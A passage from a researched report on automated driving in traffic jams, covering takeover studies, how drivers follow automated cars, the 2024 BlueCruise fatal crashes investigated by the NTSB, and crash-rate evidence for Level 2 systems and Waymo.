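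Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied handovers in real Dutch traffic jams in November 2024. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a Wizard of Oz car with a dummy steering wheel, a live view of the road and screens for mirrors. A hidden driver kept to 60 km/h even when other traffic was faster. The experimenter issued an urgent handover request if the car ahead got more than 5 s away. At 60 km/h that gap is 83 m, which would take more than 10 s to open in the invented example.

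The assessors kept watching the traffic although they were free to look away, and one theme in their comments was the need to step in early to keep traffic moving. This suggests that attentive drivers would take over before a slow system held up the cars behind. It doesn't show how well they would take over, because the assessors' pedals and steering wheel did not control the car. Driving assessors describing their thoughts aloud are also less likely than most people to become absorbed in a film.

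There is therefore little direct evidence about how drivers take back control as a jam clears. A useful experiment would have ordinary drivers take over a real car while the traffic around it accelerates, and compare how they drive with how the same people drive without automation.

### Comfort, safety and the need for a human

BMW Group says Level 3 improves both comfort and safety. The comfort claim is easy to accept because the driver may use the time in a jam to read or watch a film. The best argument for safety is that a Level 3 system has to drive without supervision and clearly ask the driver to take over, whereas a Level 2 driver has to stay alert for failures that rarely happen. The track experiments support this argument when the request comes early, but there is no evidence yet that these systems reduce crashes in real jams.

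Critics focus on the handover, because a system that stops working in rain, at roadworks and above 60 km/h has to keep returning control to a driver who may be absorbed in something else. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) concludes that BMW managed this problem without solving it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite a hazard analysis that identified 87 potentially unsafe control actions for a system of this kind, with causes ranging from sensor limits to drivers who rely on it too much.

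A system that works in more conditions and up to 130 km/h could stay on as the jam clears, which would remove many of these handovers. But it would give drivers less practice at taking over and more reason to think they will not have to. One of Wörle and Metz's participants would consider sleeping during a drive if they had driven the same route many times without a request to take over.

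## Manual driving after automation and near automated cars

A driver who takes over as a jam clears has just spent several minutes following the car ahead at a distance the system chose. That distance may influence the gap the driver then keeps. Automation may also affect people who have never used it, if they drive differently near a car that looks or moves like an automated one.

Gaps in the worked examples and in the US road experiment run from bumper to bumper. Some of the other studies do not specify the points on the cars used for measurement, so comparing headways within a study is safer than comparing them between studies.

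### Closer following after automation

In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) tested 32 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds and analysed data from 28. The participants followed a single car on an urban road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, so the study did not test driving in congested traffic.

Each person first followed a car manually, then had four periods of automation, each followed by a period of manual driving. Every period lasted about five minutes. The system kept a headway of 0.5 s in two of the automated periods and 1.5 s in the other two. During automation, one group could look around, as in a Level 2 car, while the other searched for arrows on a touch screen, as a Level 3 driver might play a game.

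| Manual driving | Average headway |
|---|---|
| Before any automation | 3.78 s |
| After automation, all drives | 2.7 s |
| After automation at 1.5 s | 0.90 s shorter than before |
| After automation at 0.5 s | 1.25 s shorter than before |
| No car ahead at the takeover | 0.92 s shorter than before |
| Car ahead at the takeover | 1.23 s shorter than before |

Automation may not have caused the whole drop in headway from 3.78 to 2.7 s. The first drive was always manual, and its headways were unusually long, perhaps because drivers were still getting used to the simulator. No comparison group drove manually throughout. Following at 0.5 s instead of 1.5 s during automation shortened later manual headways by an extra 0.35 s. This result is more convincing because half of the drivers experienced the short automated headway first and half the long one.

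Drivers who had been looking at the touch screen shortened their headways as much as those who had been free to watch the road. The touch screen users may have glanced up during automation, and all drivers saw the traffic after the takeover request.

An automated headway of 0.5 s is much shorter than the UN rules allow for a Level 3 jam system, which must keep at least 1.2 s at 20 km/h. Many ACC systems have a shortest setting of about 1 s, so their effect might fall between the two effects that Louw and colleagues measured.

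Louw and colleagues conclude that drivers were unaware of the change, but the evidence for this is weaker. After the 0.5 s condition, 92% correctly denied keeping the same distance as the system had, since they kept about 2.5 s. Drivers disagreed about whether automation had changed their driving. After the 1.5 s condition, agreement that it had changed was negatively correlated with headway (−0.34). The researchers interpret this as a mismatch between belief and behaviour, but it could also mean that drivers who reported a change were following more closely.

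### How long the effect lasts

The Leeds experiment shows a carry-over of about five minutes, the length of each manual drive. It persisted after the original lead car left and drivers came up behind a new one. Louw and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which drivers followed more closely for a while after leaving an automated convoy, but they leave open whether weeks or months of using automation would have the same effect.

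Louw and colleagues cite other research on ACC, with mixed results. Experienced users in one study kept longer headways and drove more slowly, while another study found no change in either. They count the Munich rush-hour study among those that found shorter headways, but in dense traffic its drivers' headway barely changed when they switched ACC off. That result covers only the first 10 seconds of manual driving, but it comes from real congestion and shows no sign of the Leeds effect.

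### A car with a "self-driving" sticker

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested how other drivers respond to an automated car, using a Toyota Prius that could pass for one. In some runs it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a sticker that read "Self-driving". The same professional driver drove it in every run, holding the bottom of the steering wheel when the car was supposed to be automated. Eighteen men took part, driving their own cars on a straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, with a 60 km/h limit and traffic of about 30 vehicles an hour.

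Each participant waited beside the road as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. He then followed it for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down. Participants signalled that they would accept significantly smaller gaps in front of the "automated" car than in front of the ordinary one. They also moved back in closer to it after overtaking. They did not follow it more closely overall, as about half kept longer headways behind it and half kept shorter ones.

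Soni and colleagues suggest that people relied on the automated car to keep a safe distance when it was behind them, but not when they controlled the gap themselves. This fits the worry that drivers will take advantage of cautious automated cars. But participants only signalled when they would pull out, which involves no risk. The satellite receivers could also be wrong by 4 m, or 0.24 s at 60 km/h, so the test could have missed a small change in following distance.

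Before the last three "automated" runs, some participants read that the car drove very safely and could predict other people's behaviour. In those runs, they moved back in after overtaking with an average headway of 1.3 s, compared with 1.7 s in runs without any information. The difference is 4.4 m at 40 km/h. Practice may explain part of this reduction, because participants always received the information late in the experiment, but those who read a negative description showed no such change.

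This road was almost empty, so the results do not show how closely people would merge in a jam. Drivers in a queue have less room and more reason to take a small gap. If they also expect an automated car to yield, they may cut in closer in front of it than in front of an ordinary car.

### A labelled car on Maryland motorways

In the US experiment, reported in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) drove a Cadillac on motorways in Maryland in 2019. The surrounding drivers did not know they were in a study. The car looked ordinary on some trips and on others had large "self-driving" signs, a roof pod and an illuminated sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". The researchers made half of the trips manually and half with Super Cruise, the car's Level 2 system, and drove between 9:30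 a.m. and 3:30 p.m. to avoid severe congestion.

The table combines manual and Super Cruise trips. Close following and cut-ins count only when the Cadillac was traveling at least 25 mph (40 km/h).

| Behaviour of other drivers | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed within 1 s for at least 20 s | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 105 of 743 (14.1%) | 72 of 705 (10.2%) |
| Moved in less than 0.6 s ahead | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 58 of 455 (12.7%) | 59 of 414 (14.3%) |
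| Looked at the car for over 2 s while passing | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 354 of 1,246 (28.4%) | 404 of 1,312 (30.8%) |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 54 of 1,300 (4.2%) | 74 of 1,386 (5.3%) |

The signs made no significant difference to cut-ins or close following overall. Drivers less often followed closely when the sign read "ON" than when it read "OFF", but the figure for the unmarked car was between the two. With so many comparisons, this difference could easily be due to chance.

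The signs clearly attracted attention. Other cars took about 5.5 to 6 s to pass the car when it had signs and about 4.5 s when it did not. People in 28 passing cars appeared to photograph it. The observer who judged the glances from the back seat knew whether the car had signs. This may have influenced the counts but is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

In a jam, such curiosity could be a problem because cars stay side by side for longer. In the earlier example of a queue moving at 18 km/h, a 2 s glance at the next lane would take up most of the 2.8 s before a collision. Few people in Maryland would have seen an automated car in 2019, so the effect should fade as these cars become familiar.

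### Following an automated car in a simulated jam

Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, studied slow traffic directly. In a Delft simulator, 47 people joined a line of slow vehicles on a single-lane road. The line mostly moved at 30 to 70 km/h and made one hard stop. Each person drove four times, behind a car that looked either automated or ordinary.

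The experiment also varied driving style, but only earlier on the route, where automated-style cars obeyed the speed limit and kept constant headways. In the jam, the lead cars differed only in appearance. The study therefore tested how a label and earlier experience affect drivers, not how drivers respond to a lead car that drives more steadily in a jam.

The researchers fitted the Intelligent Driver Model and a variant of it to each drive. The fitted standstill gap was about 1.5 m shorter behind the car that looked automated. The fitted time gap, which matters more when traffic is moving, did not change significantly. If every second car in a queue of 100 looked automated and people drove the cars behind them, shortening each of those gaps by 1.5 m would shorten the queue by about 75 m. That would recover some of the road that ACC cars with long standstill gaps take up.

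The estimate is uncertain. The average distance to the car ahead was 56.5 m, and the models' typical error was 14 m, about a quarter of that. The standstill gap also depended on practice. It was over 2 m shorter in the second and fourth drives than in the first. Reddy and colleagues balanced the order of the drives and adjusted for it, but a simpler comparison across the four conditions found no significant difference in standstill gap. Differences between people were larger, with drivers over 70 stopping about 4 m further back than those under 45.

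### When more of the traffic is automated

A single automated car may influence human drivers less than a road full of them. Reddy and colleagues cite a simulator experiment, published in 2023 by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, that varied the share of automated cars. The automated cars looked ordinary but kept shorter headways, reacted faster and obeyed the speed limit strictly.

| Share of automated cars | Participants' median headway | Median closing speed |
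|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09 s | 1.31 m/s |
| Half | 1.70 s | 0.76 m/s |
| All | 1.35 s | 0.23 m/s |

Drivers may have imitated the short gaps around them. They may also have felt able to follow more closely because the traffic was more even, as the falling closing speed suggests. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the automated cars kept both short gaps and steady speeds. It varied the mix of cars and was not designed to reproduce a motorway jam.

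Another simulator study that they cite, by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, used automated cars that kept longer gaps than the human-driven ones. On the open motorway, participants' average headway rose from 3 to 3.5 s when they drove among these cars, which is consistent with imitation. Near on-ramps, where the right-hand lane was more congested, it fell from 2.3 to 1.3 s. People who copy a long gap on an open road may therefore not do so when others are merging.

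Imitation may also depend on drivers continuing to see the short gaps. In a British simulator experiment that Soni and colleagues cite, people followed more closely when driving beside tightly spaced convoys of automated vehicles, but the effect did not carry over when the convoys changed.

Automated trucks had the opposite effect in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026). As their share of traffic rose in a simulator, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at short gaps fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers may stay back from a truck because it blocks their view, whether or not it is automated. The study looked at traffic near ramps, not a stationary queue, and differences between drivers were again larger than the experimental effects.

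### Why people follow automated cars more closely

Drivers could respond to what they believe about an automated car or to how it moves. Two small field tests, each with one car following another, examined these effects separately. In Zhao and colleagues' test of ten drivers in China, those who trusted automated cars followed a recognisable one more closely, while sceptics stayed further back. Both groups drove as usual when they could not recognise it. In Rahmati and colleagues' test in the United States, nine drivers followed a car that looked the same throughout but sometimes reproduced an automated car's speed pattern. They kept shorter headways behind that pattern, and their speed varied about 19% less.

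Both tests involved controlled driving, not traffic jams. Together with the Delft experiments, they suggest that labelling a car as automated has little average effect by itself on how closely people follow it when it is moving, because the responses of trusting and sceptical drivers may offset each other. A lead car that drives more steadily seems to have a more consistent effect.

Recordings from public roads are harder to interpret. Reddy and colleagues cite an analysis of Waymo data in which human drivers kept an average headway of 2.23 s behind automated cars and 2.38 s behind human-driven ones. The shorter headway could reflect trust in automated cars, or differences in where and how the leading cars were driving.

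Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) prepared a larger comparison of people following an automated test car and people following a human-driven one, in *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*. The recordings come from city streets. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) describes traffic in both the Lyft and Waymo data as slower than on motorways and subject to interruptions. This makes the data more relevant to jams than data from empty roads, but a motorway queue may stop and start for an hour, while a queue at a traffic light clears when the light changes.

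In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used the Lyft data to test three ways headways could be shorter behind automated cars without any change in drivers' attitudes or habits. They did this by dividing the data into comparable groups (stratification) and by simulation.

As in comparisons of driving with ACC on and off, the two sets of recordings may contain different mixes of car-following situations, which can make average headways differ even if nobody drives differently. Stratification removes this false difference by comparing headways within each situation, such as steady driving or pulling away.

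Automated cars may also vary their speed less, which could let drivers follow them more closely. For example, a driver might never want the headway to fall below 1.2 s. If an erratic leader makes the headway swing by 0.6 s either way, the driver needs an average of 1.8 s. If a steadier leader reduces the swing to 0.2 s, an average of 1.4 s gives the same safety margin. A steady human leader would have the same effect. Simulation can test this by placing the same model driver behind leaders that vary their speed by different amounts.

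Third, automated cars may have a different driving style, such as gentler acceleration. Suppose a follower always pulls away at 1.5 m/s². If the leader accelerates to 10 m/s (36 km/h) at 2 m/s², the gap grows by 8.3 m, which adds 0.83 s to the headway at that speed. If the leader also accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the gap does not grow. A simulation can change the leader's style while keeping the follower's rules the same.

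Jiao and colleagues found that all three mechanisms contributed to the shorter headways. Drivers may still have changed their behaviour, but the raw difference overstates the change. They also found that uniform, stable driving matters for reliably shorter headways. Driving in a motorway queue full of stop-and-go waves is neither uniform nor stable, so the reduction measured behind Lyft's cars may not appear there.

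TGSIM filmed automated cars in motorway traffic, which is closer to the conditions of a jam. But Beigi and colleagues grouped the vehicles by who or what was driving them, not by what they were following. Their comparison therefore describes how human drivers and automated cars follow other vehicles. It does not establish that people drive differently behind automated cars.

### When a shorter headway is dangerous

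A short headway is dangerous when the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind responds late. If both cars start at the same speed and brake to a stop, and the follower brakes no harder than the leader, the minimum safe headway is:

response time + (speed ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ follower's braking − 1 ÷ leader's braking)

A driver who responds after 1.2 s and brakes at 5 m/s² behind a car braking at 6 m/s² needs a headway of 1.37 s at 36 km/h and 1.7 s at 108 km/h. In slow traffic, nearly all of this headway is response time.

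Drivers in Leeds shortened their own headway by an extra 0.35 s after the shorter automated headway, which could therefore matter in a jam, if it occurs there. Suppose a driver at 18 km/h follows at 1.15 s instead of 1.5 s, both cars brake at 5 m/s², and the driver responds after 1.3 s. The driver hits the stopped car ahead at about 10 km/h, but would have stopped 1 m short of it at the longer headway. On a motorway at 108 km/h, the same reduction would lead to a collision with a closing speed of 23 km/h.

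A steadier leader can more than make up for the lost distance. If the car ahead slows only from 18 to 11 km/h, the same driver at 1.15 s has to brake at only 0.6 m/s². This helps only if the leader avoids hard braking. An automated car that has driven smoothly for an hour may still stop abruptly when another car cuts in, and a driver who has moved closer in response to the smooth driving then has less time to react. Many commercial ACC systems also amplify slowdowns, so people have no good reason to follow cars that use them more closely in a jam.

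Driving can be safer even with shorter gaps when a system controls the distance to the car ahead. In Geffen and colleagues' study, electric cars using ACC kept shorter gaps than the petrol cars but had over 85% fewer critical safety events. A person driving behind such a car benefits from its steadier speed, but still needs as much time as before to notice its brake lights.

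## Crashes inside jams and at the end of the queue

Drivers in a jam mostly risk hitting the car just ahead at low speed, while drivers arriving at the back of the jam risk hitting stopped traffic at motorway speed. Assistance may affect these crashes differently, because a system that follows a slow car well may still fail to recognise a stopped one from far away. Distances in this section's worked examples are measured from the front of the moving car to the rear of the stopped one.

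### From a dented bumper to a fatal crash

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the driver responds, plus the distance it needs for braking:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The table assumes a response time of 1.5 s and braking at 7 m/s². The last column gives the impact speed for a driver who has exactly this much room but responds 1 s later.

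| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Impact speed if 1 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 7.5 m | 1.8 m | 9 m | 18 km/h |
| 36 km/h | 15 m | 7 m | 22 m | 36 km/h |
| 72 km/h | 30 m | 29 m | 59 m | 60 km/h |
| 108 km/h | 45 m | 64 m | 109 m | 74 km/h |

A driver who reacts late at 18 km/h hits the other car before braking at all, but the damage is usually limited. At 108 km/h, the late driver brakes hard but still hits the other car at 74 km/h.

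The risk of injury rises more steeply than the impact speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites a study by Doecke and colleagues, which found that the probability of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph (119 km/h) and less than 1% at 39 mph (63 km/h). A system that prevents a few crashes at the back of the queue could therefore save more lives than one that prevents many bumps inside jams.

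### Why a stopped car is hard to detect

Radar is good at measuring how fast an object is approaching. But everything that stands still approaches at the car's own speed, so a stopped car can be hard to tell from a sign or a bridge. Braking for a bridge may surprise the driver behind, and in dense traffic it could start a stop-and-go wave. Manufacturers therefore design their systems to brake less readily for stationary objects.

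Ford designed the ACC in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E to ignore some stopped vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h). According to the NTSB, it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. The owner's manual does not mention this.

The rule makes little difference inside a jam, where speeds are lower and the sensors have usually tracked the car ahead as it slowed to a stop. It matters more at the back of a queue, where the last car may already have stopped when it comes into sensor range. The car in the earlier example approaches a queue at 110 km/h, which is above Ford's limit, so Ford's ACC would not brake if the queue had already stopped.

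ACC also needs to recognise a stopped car much sooner than automatic emergency braking does. From 110 km/h, a car needs about 156 m to stop at 3 m/s², which is firm braking for ACC, but only about 48 m if it brakes as hard as its tyres allow. Emergency braking can start later, when the sensors have a better view, but that leaves no room for a late decision.

On the Mach-E, emergency braking requires a combined camera and radar confidence score of 5, the highest on a scale from 0 to 5. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to reach that score for a stationary car approached at high speed in the dark.

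The Mach-E had performed well in crash-avoidance tests, but mostly at speeds closer to those of a jam. The US government and IIHS tested emergency braking for a stopped car at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), while European tests went up to 50 mph (80 km/h). IIHS raised its maximum test speed to 43 mph (69 km/h) in 2025.

A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 is much stricter. Emergency braking will have to avoid a stopped car from speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph it only has to activate. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if the system began braking about 45 m away, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. By the injury figures above, slowing that much would prevent most serious injuries, but the rule does not require any particular reduction in speed above 62 mph.

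### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

In two fatal crashes in 2024, neither the driver of a Ford Mach-E nor its Level 2 system, BlueCruise, responded to a stopped vehicle. BlueCruise was in hands-off mode in both crashes.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on Interstate 10 at 9:48 p.m. when it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB found no sign that either the Mach-E's driver or its systems had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

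The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 400 m, or 12 s. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The Ford's camera recorded where he looked during the last five seconds before the crash.

| Driver looked at | For | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
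| Central screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

If the driver had recognised the danger at the start of his first look at the road, he would have had just enough room to stop. At its speed, the car would have travelled 50 m during a response time of 1.5 s and another 57 m under full braking. By the second look, braking alone could no longer prevent the crash.

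Yet the monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It issued an alert after a driver had looked away continuously for 5 s, but restarted the count whenever it detected a glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 s. A driver could in principle look away for 4.8 s, glance up for 0.2 s and repeat this without receiving an alert. At 120 km/h, the car covers 160 m in 4.8 s.

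The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 s before the crash, each after at least 5 s of looking away. The NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 s. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates cars for safety, expects the best systems to warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 s within 30 s, and only a 2 s look at the road resets the count. A system built to that standard would probably have warned this driver earlier.

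The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver was distracted by the screen and relied too much on the automation. It could not establish why the Honda had stopped, though the Honda driver's very high blood alcohol level may have contributed. The Ford's BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, so investigators could not tell whether its sensors had detected the Honda.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

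Eight days later, a Mach-E hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. It first hit a Hyundai Elantra, whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h).

This time the camera recorded the driver looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a photograph from the same camera showed her holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

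The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. It concluded that she failed to respond because of a combination of alcohol, probable phone use, reliance on the automation and speeding. The evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

The BlueCruise module did record this crash. Two seconds before impact, the sensors were tracking a moving vehicle 71 m ahead, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. They did not register the Elantra as a stationary vehicle until 0.4 s before impact, when it was 15 m away, and then with a confidence score of 0. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 s, too late for anyone to react.

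The Ford's speed reduced the time available to both the driver and the sensors. The curve and crest of the road limited the view to about 160 m, which gave them roughly 5 s at the Ford's speed, compared with almost 8 s at the 45 mph speed limit. The NTSB concluded that at the limit, the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

### A stopped car and a stopped queue

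In both the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes, a Level 2 car approached a stationary vehicle at high speed, and neither the system nor the driver reacted. This makes the crashes relevant to the end of a queue, although neither involved one. Police recorded no congestion in Philadelphia, and a witness in San Antonio described the traffic as sparse.

A real queue may be easier to notice because it usually has many brake lights, and cars in several lanes slow down together. Rush-hour drivers also expect stopped traffic more than late-night drivers do. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people often recognised a hazard from less than half a second of video when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% of clips did, people missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A commuter who meets the same queue every morning may therefore be better prepared than a driver who meets one behind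 an unexpected breakdown.

A queue may also fill every lane, leaving no room to swerve. If the car ahead changes lanes at the last moment, it can reveal a stopped vehicle that it had hidden from the following driver and the sensors. Something like this may have happened in Philadelphia, but the NTSB could not be sure because the module saved only two seconds of data from before the crash.

### What investigators wanted changed

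The NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count repeated short glances away and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The NTSB also asked the regulator NHTSA to require such monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems.

It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. Drivers could switch the braking off and still use BlueCruise, though neither driver had done so. Another recommendation concerns speed. Ford's system for adapting to speed limits was optional and let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. In the Philadelphia roadworks, that margin would still have allowed 65 mph.

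These changes would help most when a car is approaching a queue. Better monitoring makes the driver more likely to see the stopped cars, and a lower speed gives both driver and sensors more time. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, and it has criticised the government for not acting on its earlier proposals about Level 2.

NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it. In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a letter to Ford, NHTSA said it knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. So few cases can show how a system fails, but not how often it fails or whether drivers without it would have crashed less.

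### Insurance claims and emergency braking

Cars with Level 2 assistance usually also have automatic emergency braking. If they crash less than older cars with neither, the reduction may come entirely from emergency braking, which also works when the driver has Level 2 switched off. Researchers therefore need to compare cars that have both with cars that have emergency braking alone.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's partner for insurance research, made such comparisons for Nissan and BMW models. eDriving reports HLDI's figures for BMW and Mini cars from model years 2013 to 2017. Collision claims cover damage to the insured car, and property damage liability claims cover damage that car does to other people's property.

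| Equipment | Collision claims | Property damage liability claims |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | −7% | −13% |
| The same, plus ACC | No greater change | −25% |
| The same, plus Level 2 | No significant further reduction | No significant further reduction |

Compared with cars that had neither emergency braking nor ACC, cars with only emergency braking had 13% fewer liability claims and cars with both had 25% fewer. Cars with both therefore had about 14% fewer claims than cars with only emergency braking. This might be because ACC keeps longer gaps, but people who pay for ACC may also drive differently or in different places.

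The Nissan data also showed no significant extra benefit from Level 2. These findings don't prove that Level 2 has no effect, because IIHS notes that the claims data don't include the type of road or whether the system was on. The claims also include many low-speed collisions on roads where drivers would rarely use Level 2.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one claim in 20 comes from driving with Level 2 on, and that the system prevents a fifth of the crashes that would otherwise happen then. Total claims would fall by 1%, too little to stand out from ordinary variation. If the system instead caused a fifth more crashes, the 1% rise would be equally hard to detect.

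Jam assistance is meant to work at low speed, so some of the minor bumps in the claims data are crashes it might prevent. But without knowing the type of road, researchers cannot tell a bump in a motorway queue from one in a car park.

*Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) narrowed the comparison to rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways and similar roads, where Level 2 should matter most. It covered 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs, using police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, according to CleanTechnica (2024). The NTSB's summary says the study found that Level 2 did not reduce crash rates beyond the reduction from crash-avoidance systems, after adjusting for factors such as headlight quality.

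This is better evidence than the insurance claims because it excludes most of the irrelevant crashes. But Cicchino also could not tell whether drivers had the system on, and her study did not isolate traffic jams. The cars are now at least seven model years old. The results do not support selling Level 2 as a safety feature, but they also do not show what a newer system does in a queue.

### Driverless cars on city streets

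The clearest reduction in crashes comes from cars without a human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's Level 4 cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, and found that the Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile.

The crash counts were not directly comparable, because companies had to report even trivial contact involving a driverless car, while people often leave minor crashes unreported. The researchers began with 1,692 reports from several companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not real crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 159. Of those,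 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference in rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | about 203 | −68% | −75% to −60% |
| Rear-ended another vehicle | 2 | about 22 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Another vehicle rear-ended it | 13 | about 22 | −40% | −65% to +3% |

The expected numbers are the human crash rates multiplied by Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles (80 million km). Both rear-end rows include only two-vehicle crashes. The difference in how often Waymo cars ran into others is large enough to be convincing even with only two crashes, but the difference in how often others ran into them could be due to chance.

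That 40% figure is relevant to the concern that people follow automated cars too closely. It doesn't indicate that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often, but it also doesn't measure how close the drivers behind them were.

These results depend on judgements about brief and partly censored crash descriptions. The researchers counted every "maybe" as reportable, which would, if anything, overstate Waymo's crash rate. Earlier studies with other methods also found lower crash rates. The advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about the same, but that result is based on few miles.

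The 68% figure does not apply to Level 2 systems, because a Waymo car does not rely on someone inside to notice what it has missed. Drivers failed to do this in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS notes that supervising a Level 2 system brings different risks, because the task is monotonous and many drivers trust the system too much.

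The figure does not apply to motorway jams either, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study and the researchers excluded human drivers' crashes on them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less. The cars probably met plenty of slow traffic, but they could not have hit the back of a motorway queue at 110 km/h.

### What the crash data leave out

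US crash records rarely include congestion in a form researchers can use. The Pennsylvania police noted that there was no queue in Philadelphia, but none of the crash-rate studies above separates jams from moving traffic. Speed limits are a poor substitute, because a motorway with a 70 mph limit keeps it even when traffic is stationary.

Since 2021, a federal order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The crash must involve a death, a hospital trip, an inflated airbag, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Bumps in a crawling queue are the most common kind of jam crash, but most meet none of these conditions, so manufacturers don't have to report them.

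It probably misses some serious crashes too. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports come from crash data that its cars send to the company automatically, whereas Ford's data programmes were not built to detect crashes.

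Even complete counts would not give a crash rate without the miles driven with the system on. Tesla's count is about 70 times Ford's, but if Tesla drivers had used Level 2 for 70 times as many miles, the two rates would be about the same. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers report these miles. NHTSA has not required it, though Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

Changes in the reporting rules also make it harder to follow trends. Since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report the most trivial incidents involving driverless cars. A fall in reports after that date could therefore reflect the new threshold rather than an improvement in safety. The change does not affect Teoh and colleagues' data, which end in 2024.

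The European Union requires new cars to record whether systems such as ACC and emergency braking were active in the 30 seconds before a crash. The United States has lengthened the recording of speed and braking from 5 to 20 seconds, but does not require data on Level 2 systems. European recorders could therefore help investigators establish which system was on when a car hit a queue, but they would need another source of data on the surrounding traffic.

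### Which claims rest on crashes

Because of these gaps, many claims about safety in jams are based on surrogate measures such as headway or hard braking. The table separates these claims from those based on crashes.

| Claim | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 adds no clear benefit to emergency braking | Crashes (insurance claims and police reports) | General traffic and motorways |
| A Level 2 car can hit a stopped vehicle without braking | Crashes (two investigations) | Motorways without a queue |
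| Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead | Crashes | City streets |
| Level 2 systems often handle cut-ins badly | Surrogate (AAA's driver interventions) | Motorway jams |
| Short headways are less likely with ACC and lane centring | Surrogate (Varotto and colleagues) | Dutch motorways |
| Wave-damping cars reduce hard braking | Surrogate (braking on a ring, speed variance on a motorway) | Stop-and-go traffic |
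| Most drivers who take over resolve the conflict within 5 s | Surrogate (time to collision) | Mixed roads |

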